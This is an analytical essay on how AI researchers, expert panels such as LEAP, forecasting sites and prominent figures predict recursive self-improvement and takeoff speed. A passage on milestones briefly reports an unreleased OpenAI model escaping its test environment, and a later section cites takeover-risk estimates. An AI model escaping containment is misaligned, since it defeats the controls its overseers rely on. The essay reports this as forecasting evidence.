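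Every participant at a leading company reported regular internal discussions of recursive self-improvement, and participants said these were encouraged. By contrast, one PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Company researchers may know something that academics don't, they may have joined because they already believed in rapid progress, or money and their colleagues' opinions may have influenced their beliefs. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered similar explanations for an older gap, in which people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) predicted that human-level AI would arrive about eighteen years sooner than other AI researchers did. Grace compared how each group's predictions were spread over time, but found that expertise, selection and over-optimism would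 all produce similar patterns. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* put the effect of selection at no more than about two decades. Since that is roughly the whole gap, the estimate doesn't rule out any of the explanations.

Following the same people over several years would be more informative, because the explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | When people join a company | When people leave | Insiders' near-term forecasts |
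|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Their views change after they see internal results | Their views last until the information goes out of date | More accurate than outsiders' |
| Self-selection | They already held these views | Their views stay the same, though doubters are likelier to leave | No more accurate |
| Financial or social pressure | Their views change even if they learn nothing new | Their views drift back | Too optimistic |

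Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, show how hard such a study would be. In 2019 they recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 expert survey but could match usable answers for only 49. Few people in a group that size would have moved between a university and a leading AI company.

### How well each explanation fits

Company researchers have private information, and one participant described seeing colleagues' objections repeatedly turn out to be false. But first-hand experience can mislead. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) distinguished how much faster AI makes a task from how much more value it creates. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in a fraction of the usual time but add little value because the project hardly needed one.

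People without inside access to AI companies can also think that existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best human scientists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including about ten safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge. When asked to rate their agreement with this claim from 1 to 5, the safety researchers averaged 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a person's intellectual community can matter more to their view than whether they work for a company.

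Zhang and colleagues also found no clear difference between academics and people in industry. The academics expected to wait about 19% longer for human-level AI, but the margin of error runs from 16% shorter to 69% longer. "Industry" in both surveys covers far more than the few companies building the most advanced models, so people at those companies could still have different expectations from everyone else.

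Selection almost certainly explains part of the gap. Participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the leading companies, and a sceptic has less reason to take a job building something they think won't work.

Companies also have a financial reason to exaggerate. But the divide appeared even in anonymous interviews, where participants had little need to repeat their employer's public position. This is evidence against deliberate hype, but not against wishful thinking. The former company researchers had mixed views, which would fit with pressure fading after people leave. But there were only four of them, and it is just as plausible that doubters were more likely to quit.

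In July 2026, company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). By Field's count, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement. This looks like stronger evidence against hype, although signing didn't necessarily mean defying an employer, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that his company had helped shape the wording. Some signers were still cautious, and 267 of the 1,134 signatures are anonymous in the copy of the list that akrolsmir posted on a code-sharing site in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

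The signers also said little about takeoff speed. They wrote that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". thezvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

Academics face pressures too. If discussing an intelligence explosion puts them at risk of ridicule or, as one company researcher claimed, of losing funding, their scepticism isn't a neutral baseline. The case for giving company researchers extra weight is strongest on how much AI helps with research today, because they can observe it. Neither group has observed what happens after full automation.

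### Milestones since the interviews

Field and colleagues asked participants what would signal a rapid acceleration. In the August 2026 follow-up, Field reports that AI had since passed some of these milestones. The clearest example, top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, is a weak test of foresight because one participant had already cited the "recent" Olympiad results during an interview.

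Field's other examples are closer to automated research. Sakana, an AI company, built an "AI Scientist" that has produced peer-reviewed workshop papers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set up an agent that changes training code, trains a model, checks the result, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. The agent resembles a milestone one participant had proposed, an AI that trains a small model with very little human help.

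The most popular measure was METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete on its own. One company researcher was waiting for a horizon of 40 hours and thought it might take five more doublings. AI would reach that horizon in spring 2027 at the four-month doubling time this researcher assumed, or in early 2028 at the six-month average since 2019. Field warns that the trend is becoming harder to measure reliably because it is difficult to build a set of tasks that take people several days.

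Reaching these milestones would bring the start of a takeoff closer but wouldn't show how fast the takeoff would be. A forecaster in the study suggested that companies using their most advanced systems mainly in-house would be a sign of speed. In the follow-up, Field argues that this is increasingly normal and cites an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in July 2026. But a company might hold a model back because it is dangerous, so keeping it in-house doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up research.

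### Why the same data support different forecasts

Company researchers and academics might still disagree if they saw the same data. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report on CSET's July 2025 workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that participants often talked past each other.

Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work in AI research. Toner and colleagues describe four models of how AI research works, each of which gives this fact a different meaning:

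- **Explosion:** Faster progress soon lets AI do the remaining 10% as well, and the gains keep compounding.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over more and more of the work, but discoveries become so hard to find that progress levels off anyway.
- **Amdahl's law:** The part that AI can't do limits the whole process. If people still need as long as before for the last 10%, and nothing else can proceed in the meantime, research can never go more than ten times as fast.
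- **Expanding pie:** People keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but it still depends on them.

Each side can also explain away evidence against its view. When Toner and colleagues were writing, AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools. If AI then automates many more tasks, the person expecting slow progress can reply that those were the easy ones.

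Colleagues can also disagree about the same numbers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used economic models to infer from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming that code quality had not changed (Kwa, 2026), but others at METR disagreed.

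Some data could still narrow the dispute. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether researchers must keep taking on new kinds of work, as the expanding-pie model predicts, and whether training methods are improving faster than before. Companies hold most of this information and may publish only what appeals to investors. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported OpenAI's figure of more than three days of AI research output for every day of human work, but this figure is consistent with all four models.

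### What 25 interviews can establish

Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered automated research one of the most severe risks, but this doesn't show that 80% of all AI researchers do. Even a random sample of 25 would leave a range of about 59% to 93%, and this sample wasn't random, because Field and colleagues deliberately looked for people who had worked on the subject or thought about it. They make no claim about consensus in the field.

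The smaller counts need similar care. Field alone defined the themes, and the AI model Claude sorted participants into the categories behind the charts. The team did not measure whether a second person would have sorted the answers the same way. Six participants raised the concentration of power as a concern, but the other 19 did not necessarily dismiss it, since the interviewers didn't ask everyone about it directly.

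Interviews are better at finding reasons and showing the range of views. One professor who sees no obstacle to automating a student's work is enough to show that not all academics are sceptical. The participants also identified specific disagreements that the large surveys did not cover, such as whether AI can learn to recognise a good research idea. A future survey could measure how common each answer is among thousands of researchers.

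## Expert panels and forecasting platforms

Most surveys record a researcher's opinion once, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) sends the same people new questions roughly every month, mostly worded so that someone can later check the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Anyone can join forecasting websites such as Metaculus and Manifold, and users choose which questions to answer.

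Metaculus asks forecasters directly about takeoff speed, as the number of months between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. In October 2025 the median answer was just under three years, whereas the typical AI researcher in 2023 seemed to expect decades. LEAP's published highlights contain no such question. The panel's best-known figure on fast progress, 23%, is about the state of AI in 2030, and the institute had to correct its explanation of what the figure meant.

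### The panel

LEAP has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote explanations averaging 92 words, so most of them probably gave the questions some thought.

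Because the institute chose prominent people instead of sampling at random, the results describe this panel and not AI experts in general. More than a third of the panel works on policy.

LEAP partly tests the divide that Field and colleagues found between company researchers and academics. In the first three waves, 32 of 408 comparisons between professions were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 20. But only 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If people at those companies hold unusual views, the panel's results could easily fail to show them.

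Forecasts differ much more between individual experts than between professions. Murphy and colleagues split the total spread of the forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the differences between experts, and each accounted for about half. The median expert's view therefore hides a lot of disagreement, even among people with the same job.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In LEAP's first wave, the institute described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, while household robots load dishwashers slowly and need occasional help. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI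 beats people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of research in months or even days. All three describe what AI could do at roughly human cost and reliability, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

The average expert answered 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. Murphy and colleagues contrast the 23% with company leaders' predictions that AI will reach or pass human level between 2026 and 2029.

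These scenarios are better evidence about timelines than about takeoff. If AI took over AI research in 2031 and superintelligence followed six months later, "slow" could still be the correct answer as of the end of 2030. Steady progress that reached the top level by 2030 would count as "rapid" even if AI had done nothing to speed up its own development.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

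A more basic problem with the 23% is that the institute asked for a share of votes but reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. Its question was "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for reality.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) compared the problem to an election. A forecaster might expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and have a 90% chance of winning, so the probability of winning can't be read from the expected vote share. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* worked through how this error affects the survey's numbers.

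Suppose an expert, Dana, thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If she trusts the panel to judge the outcome correctly and unanimously, she expects "rapid" to get 100% of the votes if it happens and none if it doesn't. Her average expected vote share for "rapid" is then 23%, the same as her probability. But experts already disagree about what today's AI can do, so Dana might more realistically expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her average is then 0.23 × 90% plus 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

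Whether 36% is her best answer depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of her error, which titotal says is the rule here, she should give the average, 36%. If the penalty is the size of the error, she should give the median, which is 20% because she gives that outcome a 77% chance. The same belief can therefore lead to an answer of 20%, 23% or 36%.

By the same arithmetic, an expert who expected an average vote of 23% could have held any of the beliefs in this table.

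| Votes for "rapid" if it happens | Votes for "rapid" if it doesn't | The expert's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Few panelists probably did calculations like these. The question, including the scenarios, ran to three and a half pages and didn't end with a reminder of what panelists were supposed to estimate. titotal points to a superforecaster, David Mathers, who admitted misreading it. Some panelists probably gave a probability and others a share of votes, and nobody can now separate the two kinds of answer.

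The institute responded well, though not immediately. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, first defended presenting the results as probabilities but agreed to add that each scenario was only the "best matching" of the three. After titotal took up the argument, the institute had changed the text by early December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

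The question asked panelists to predict a vote by the panel because a vote gives a definite result. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a plain question about a scenario's probability. Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, also argued that predicting the vote separates a stubborn panelist's own view from what their peers will say. titotal accepts that scoring is useful but would ask both the plain question, to learn what experts believe, and the question about the vote, to test their accuracy.

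Karger also replied that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, so an error in one of the 18 questions has little effect. That is reasonable for the report as a whole, but less reassuring for anyone interested in takeoff, because most of the other questions cover topics such as electricity use and working hours.

Bouchard's original complaint was that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, and that there was no option for AI stalling. Murphy replied that panelists who expected a stall could choose "slow" as the closest match. They could, but the labels may still have suggested to undecided panelists that the middle scenario was the sensible one. Bouchard guessed that the slow scenario had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening by the end of 2030, while Murphy said some panelists thought it had happened already. The percentages for a scenario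 are hard to interpret when people read it that differently.

There are other reasons to check short summaries of LEAP. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that a blog post on Wave 5 made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability and left out the nuance in the full report. Good Judgment has a stake in the subject because it runs the site where many superforecasters earned the title, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

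### What later waves asked

Wave 4, conducted in November and December 2025, came closest to the subject of takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the team designed the wave around the idea that AI will help build better AI until capabilities explode. The report's highlights, though, cover only the possible effects of such an explosion. The median expert expected the value of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million by the end of 2030, and the capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92. Experts gave even odds that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion.

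A 40% rise in value per employee is much smaller than one would expect if those companies were about to gain the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But it's weak evidence about takeoff, because company valuations also depend on investors' moods. Some panelists thought the high valuations were a bubble.

Wave 8 ran in April and May 2026 and asked directly about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median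 year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees on AGI this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40% and moves the date with even odds to the late 2050s. Both dates are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, not of how fast takeoff will be. Wave 8 also covered when the rapid scenario would arrive, but the highlights don't include the results.

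Panelists had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer. They rated it on the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which electricity is an 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered in both waves, the average expected level for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of them changed their forecasts by no more than one point.

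Of the outcomes in these answers, Level 10 is the closest to a completed takeoff whose effects everyone can see. Experts gave it an 11% chance by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Yet the expert figures for AGI imply about a 20% chance by 2039 (25% of 80%). The comparison is rough because it mixes an average with medians, but it suggests that panelists think AGI could arrive without radically changing the world soon afterwards. They may expect AI to improve slowly after AGI, or businesses and governments to adopt it slowly.

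In Waves 9 and 10, between May and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute told forecasters to assume slow or rapid progress by 2030 and asked about the consequences. These questions avoid the trouble over votes because nobody has to estimate how likely each scenario is. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress adds risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. But the highlights of Waves 4, 8, 9 and 10 include no forecast of how long AI would take to go from AGI to superintelligence.

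The institute's most direct work on takeoff is its small 2025 pilot with METR, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. Both groups thought that companies were unlikely to start adding computing power much faster, and that acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a model's main training run. METR also asked both groups to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained very doubtful.

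Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report a recent METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. That is still short of the pilot's threshold, which requires progress to average about three times the 2018 to 2024 pace for two years. The last two-year period before 2029 starts in January 2027, so progress would have to average that pace throughout 2027 and 2028.

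### Disagreement about progress and about its effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same scenarios but worded the question better. Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario to be the best match in 2030. Their answers are therefore real probabilities, although they still depend on how far participants trust the panel.

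| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The economists' 14% for "rapid" is well below the LEAP experts' 23%. Economists in LEAP mostly agreed with the other participants, so the new wording may explain some of the gap. Asking panelists to forecast votes tends to raise a low probability if they expect some colleagues to choose "rapid" regardless. But this explanation is only a guess, because the respondents and the questionnaire also differed.

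The survey took eight hours on average, and the team paid experts $100 an hour. The team invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished. After removing people who didn't meet its criteria, it had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 from AI policy. Only two of the economists came from its list of famous names, such as Nobel laureates. The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team adjusted the economists' results for experience and region.

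The study is most useful for its attempt to identify what people were disagreeing about. Two economists who predict different growth rates may disagree about how far AI will advance or about how those advances would affect the economy. Suppose both expect annual growth of 3.5% after rapid progress and 2.5% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 20%. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.15 percentage points. If both instead give it a 14% chance, but one expects 3% growth in that case and the other 10%, their forecasts differ by nearly a whole point.

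Karger and colleagues collected forecasters' views on whether highly capable AI will arrive and what its effects would be, then calculated how much each contributed to the spread in long-run forecasts. Most of the disagreement was about the effects. This contradicts Cunningham's earlier argument that forecasters largely agree on the economics and differ over whether such AI will arrive.

Experts may still disagree about takeoff despite this result. The rapid scenario is the highest of the three, so it covers both AI that levels off just above human ability in 2030 and AI that becomes vastly superhuman by 2032. Someone who expects the second will probably predict much higher growth for 2050. In the calculation, this difference would appear as a disagreement about economic effects, even though it is about how fast AI improves after 2030.

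Even so, economists' growth forecasts are low for a world with such capable AI. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects annual US growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expects 5.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers Wave 10 of LEAP, gives a median forecast of 5% growth for advanced economies in 2050, with a 10% chance of at least 10%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff involves growth of about 19% a year. By his economic measure, most of these experts expect no takeoff, even two decades after AI has surpassed people at most tasks.

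### What Metaculus users expect after AGI

Metaculus users can forecast takeoff speed directly. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020) covers the time between a "weak" AGI and a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (user casens, 2021) covers the time between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The table gives the site's combined forecasts.

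| Gap after weak AGI | Date | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8 to 120 months | 320 |
| Superintelligent AI | October 2025 | 32.8 months | 9 to 135 months | 332 |
| Superintelligent oracle | February 2025 | 19.1 months | 5 to 98 months | 233 |
| Superintelligent oracle | October 2025 | 22.4 months | 5 to 159 months | 240 |

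The spread of the forecasts matters as much as the median. In July 2025, Metaculus users as a group gave a 25% chance to a gap of eight months or less and a 25% chance to a gap of more than ten years, including 12% for more than fifty years. Both medians rose by about three months during 2025, a small change compared with that spread.

These forecasts measure time from the arrival of an undemanding kind of AGI. The Decoder describes it as one system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy. It must, for example, solve the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A system could pass these tests long before it could do AI research, in which case the 33 months would include time before takeoff began. But companies have little commercial reason to put all these skills into a single system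 and test it on an old video game, so AI might instead be doing most AI research before any system had officially met the criteria.

The AI researchers in the 2023 survey started from high-level machine intelligence, a much higher bar than the Metaculus starting point, so the remaining distance to superintelligence should be shorter. Yet the median researcher gave only a 10% chance of reaching superintelligence within two years, while Metaculus users gave better than a 25% chance. A generous idea of what counts as superintelligence could explain some of this gap, but the two groups do seem to disagree.

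The site's forecasts also seem inconsistent with each other. In July 2026, Metaculus showed a median of September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI, a stricter milestone. Adding the forecast 33-month gap between weak AGI and superintelligence to the earlier date puts superintelligence in about June 2030, five months before general AI. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and different groups answered the questions, with about 1,900 people forecasting general AI and 332 forecasting the gap. But a commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* complained about the same inconsistency when the predicted date for general AI was 2038, and said others had already pointed it out at least twice.

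### Scoring a question that may never resolve

Metaculus rewards accuracy with points. A standard method, the logarithmic score, gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they put on whatever happened. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of −0.61 if they report 70%, but −0.76 if they exaggerate and report 90%, because the heavy penalty for being wrong outweighs the small gain from being right. Forecasters therefore score best on average when they report what they believe. Metaculus's "peer" scores, which compare each person's score with other people's, preserve this incentive.

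Scoring motivates forecasters only if they expect to receive their scores. The question about superintelligent AI closes in 2150 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200, and the one about an oracle runs until 2300. Someone who expects a fifty-year takeoff will probably never receive points for being right. Someone who expects a takeoff of a few months might, but the points may not matter much to them in the first weeks of superintelligence. Users can still answer carefully out of curiosity or pride, but the scoring gives them little extra reason to do so or to update old forecasts.

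LEAP used a vote in 2030 so that its question could be scored within a few years, but this made the resulting number hard to interpret. The Metaculus question is clearer, but it is very unlikely to be scored soon.

Each bet on Manifold, which uses play money, also ties up the trader's funds. Suppose a contract costs 80 and pays 100 if an event doesn't happen within four years. A trader who thinks it should cost 84 expects to make only 5% over that period, or about 1.2% a year. They will usually find better uses for their money and leave the wrong price uncorrected.

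Manifold's market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* defines a fast takeoff as superintelligence arriving within six months of AGI and causing major social, political or environmental change in that time. In February 2026 traders put the chance of one before 2030 at 20%. But only 20 people had traded, and the prices made little sense. "Before 2025" stood at 1.3% and "before 2026" at 1.2%, although both dates had passed and anything that happens before 2025 also happens before 2026. The remaining option, "After 2030 / Never", stood at 84%. It covers both a slow takeoff and a fast one in 2035, so even a correct price would be weak evidence about takeoff speed.

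Another Manifold market lets users bet on whether superintelligence will arrive within six months of AGI. Monthly polls of the site's users determine when each has arrived, but the polls don't define either term. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought weak AGI existed. Traders are therefore betting on how Manifold users will apply the two terms, which could change without any change in AI.

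Strict criteria don't necessarily help, because a system might meet them without being what anyone had in mind. The seven traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the first system to satisfy Metaculus' stricter AGI question falling short of what the market's creator would call AGI.

### Who chooses to answer

Forecasters on these sites choose which questions to answer. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to estimate how many months after AGI it will arrive, so the 332 people who answered the Metaculus question probably include few sceptics. In a comment under titotal's post, Bouchard says Metaculus is heavily used by effective altruists and readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect AGI soon. Bouchard firmly doubts that AI will progress rapidly, but the description is consistent with what Metaculus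 users forecast.

Another Metaculus question shows how unusual they may be. It concerns the first year in which the world economy is at least 25% larger than in any earlier year, which would be growth far beyond anything on record. The page for Barnett's question lists a median of 3.4 years between AGI and that year, from 65 forecasters. LEAP's experts, told to suppose very capable AI by 2030, gave only a 10% chance of growth above 10% in advanced economies twenty years later. The questions differ in important ways, but definitions alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

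Because Metaculus users are self-selected, their forecasts are poor evidence of what experts in general believe, but that doesn't make the forecasts wrong. Superforecasters are chosen more carefully, yet Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had. It is harder to say whether the Metaculus forecasts are good. A second commenter on *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* objected that nobody has shown crowd forecasts to work over such long periods, especially for an event with no precedent.

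AI forecasters may soon provide another source of predictions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, so researchers could get thousands of forecasts about takeoff without waiting for volunteers. The remaining challenges it lists include conditional questions, which ask what will follow if something else happens first. How quickly superintelligence will follow AGI is a conditional question.

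## What prominent figures say, compared with the surveys

People who respond to a survey or forecasting platform all answer the same question, while famous scientists and company heads choose their own questions and definitions, so their claims need some translation before they can be compared with survey results. The clearest difference is in timelines. Several prominent people expect AI to take over AI research within a few years, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected it decades later. The difference looks smaller on how fast AI would improve after that, and it often can't be measured because the prominent person gave no probability.

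### Twelve public positions

The table below covers twelve positions. Six people are included because of a job or a prize: the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. The other six entries are well-known sceptics and independent analysts who wrote or spoke about self-improvement in the autumn of 2026. Someone else could reasonably have chosen a different six, so the number of rows on each side doesn't show how opinion is divided.

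Sam Altman set out his views in the essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), and Dario Amodei set out his in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Demis Hassabis spoke on a panel in Davos, and Yann LeCun spoke on Lex Fridman's podcast. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan co-wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) and share a row. Yoshua Bengio's row comes from the white paper he wrote with Chan and colleagues. Geoffrey Hinton also co-wrote that paper, but his row uses a later post on X, which 董 reported in Chinese in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*.

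Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, made the sceptical case in a guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). The remaining statements come from one podcast. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with Christiano, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brings together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Patel gives his own view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

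| Who | Statement | Date | Subject | Probability | Position or stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | The takeoff has started, and a decade of research might come to take a year or a month | June 2025 | Speed | None | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Amodei | AI may be one to two years from building its successor by itself | January 2026 | Timeline | None | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
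| Hassabis | It is unclear whether the self-improvement loop can run without people | January 2026 | Speed | None, but 50% for human-level AI by 2030 | Head of Google DeepMind |
| Hinton | Many leading researchers have only recently come to believe an intelligence explosion may happen soon | October 2026 | Timeline | None | Left Google in 2023 |
| Bengio | Automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less | September 2026 | Speed | None | Founded LawZero, a nonprofit working on AI safety |
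| LeCun | Human-level AI will come through gradual progress, not as an event | March 2024 | Speed | None | At Meta then; has since founded a start-up pursuing an alternative to language models |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | AI may automate AI research without reaching superintelligence, and institutions will set the pace of its effects | November 2026 | Speed | None | Academics; two of them wrote a sceptical book, *AI Snake Oil* |
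| Naam | An intelligence explosion is not imminent | September 2026 | Timeline | None | Futurist and novelist |
| Christiano | Superintelligence arrives within a year if developers don't slow down | November 2026 | Timeline | About 1 in 3 | Member of OpenAI's board |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | November 2026 | Both | Over 50% | Leads the AI Futures Project |
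| Erdil | The same event | November 2026 | Both | About 20% | Co-founded a start-up that aims to automate work |
| Patel | A year of automated research will bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 | November 2026 | Speed | None | Podcaster with sponsors that sell software tools |

Only three of the twelve prominent figures gave a number for their claim about self-improvement, and all three are analysts who forecast regularly. The company heads and Turing laureates gave no numbers, and most of their statements use "may", "might" or "could", words that are consistent with almost any probability above zero.

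### Placing the statements on the survey results

Christiano's forecast is the easiest to compare with the surveys. The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Christiano's forecast was for AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which could hardly arrive long before HLMI, since HLMI only has to match people at every task. The survey therefore implies a chance of less than about 10% for an event to which he gives a one in three chance.

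Christiano's forecast also implies a view of takeoff speed. AI has not yet automated AI research, so if superintelligence arrives within a year, the whole takeoff must take less than a year. He must therefore think a takeoff that short has at least a one in three chance, provided nobody slows down. The Metaculus forecast from October 2025 implies roughly a 30% chance of a gap of a year or less between weak AGI and superintelligence. Metaculus measures from a different starting point, and Christiano's actual figure could be well above one in three, but on this evidence his timeline is more unusual than his view of takeoff speed.

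People who quote Christiano also need to check which of his numbers they are using. His one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace is a forecast of AI progress, but his other two numbers are estimates of risk. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

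Kokotajlo and Erdil are harder to compare with the survey because they were discussing a less advanced endpoint, AI that is more competent than any human expert. The survey's takeoff questions start at roughly that level, HLMI, and ask how long it takes to get to AI that is vastly better. Patel's endpoint is also lower, since he calls AI superintelligent once it is at least as good as the best experts in every field. His prediction of superintelligence soon after automated research therefore mostly covers the period before HLMI. A researcher could agree with that prediction and still give only a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of HLMI.

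The closest match for Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts is METR's 2025 exercise, which had the same deadline. Its median probability for a threefold acceleration was 20% among specialists and 8% among superforecasters. Erdil sounds sceptical only in comparison with Kokotajlo, the other podcast guest. He gave the same probability as the specialists for an event that sounds more demanding, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The 2023 survey's combined forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116, and its date for HLMI was 2047.

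Patel's claim implies progress about six times as fast, because it fits the progress from GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-6, released in 2026, into one year. The survey question was about a tenfold speed-up in technology of all kinds. Patel could be right about AI even if the world's technology speeds up much less overall, so his claim doesn't conflict with the median answer of a 20% chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years of HLMI.

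Altman's "decade in a year" would be a tenfold speedup, and a decade in a month would be 120-fold. He was describing what would follow if AI made such research possible, and he didn't say how likely that was. If he meant that it was probable soon after human-level AI, he thought it much more likely than the median respondent did, though most respondents would agree that it is possible.

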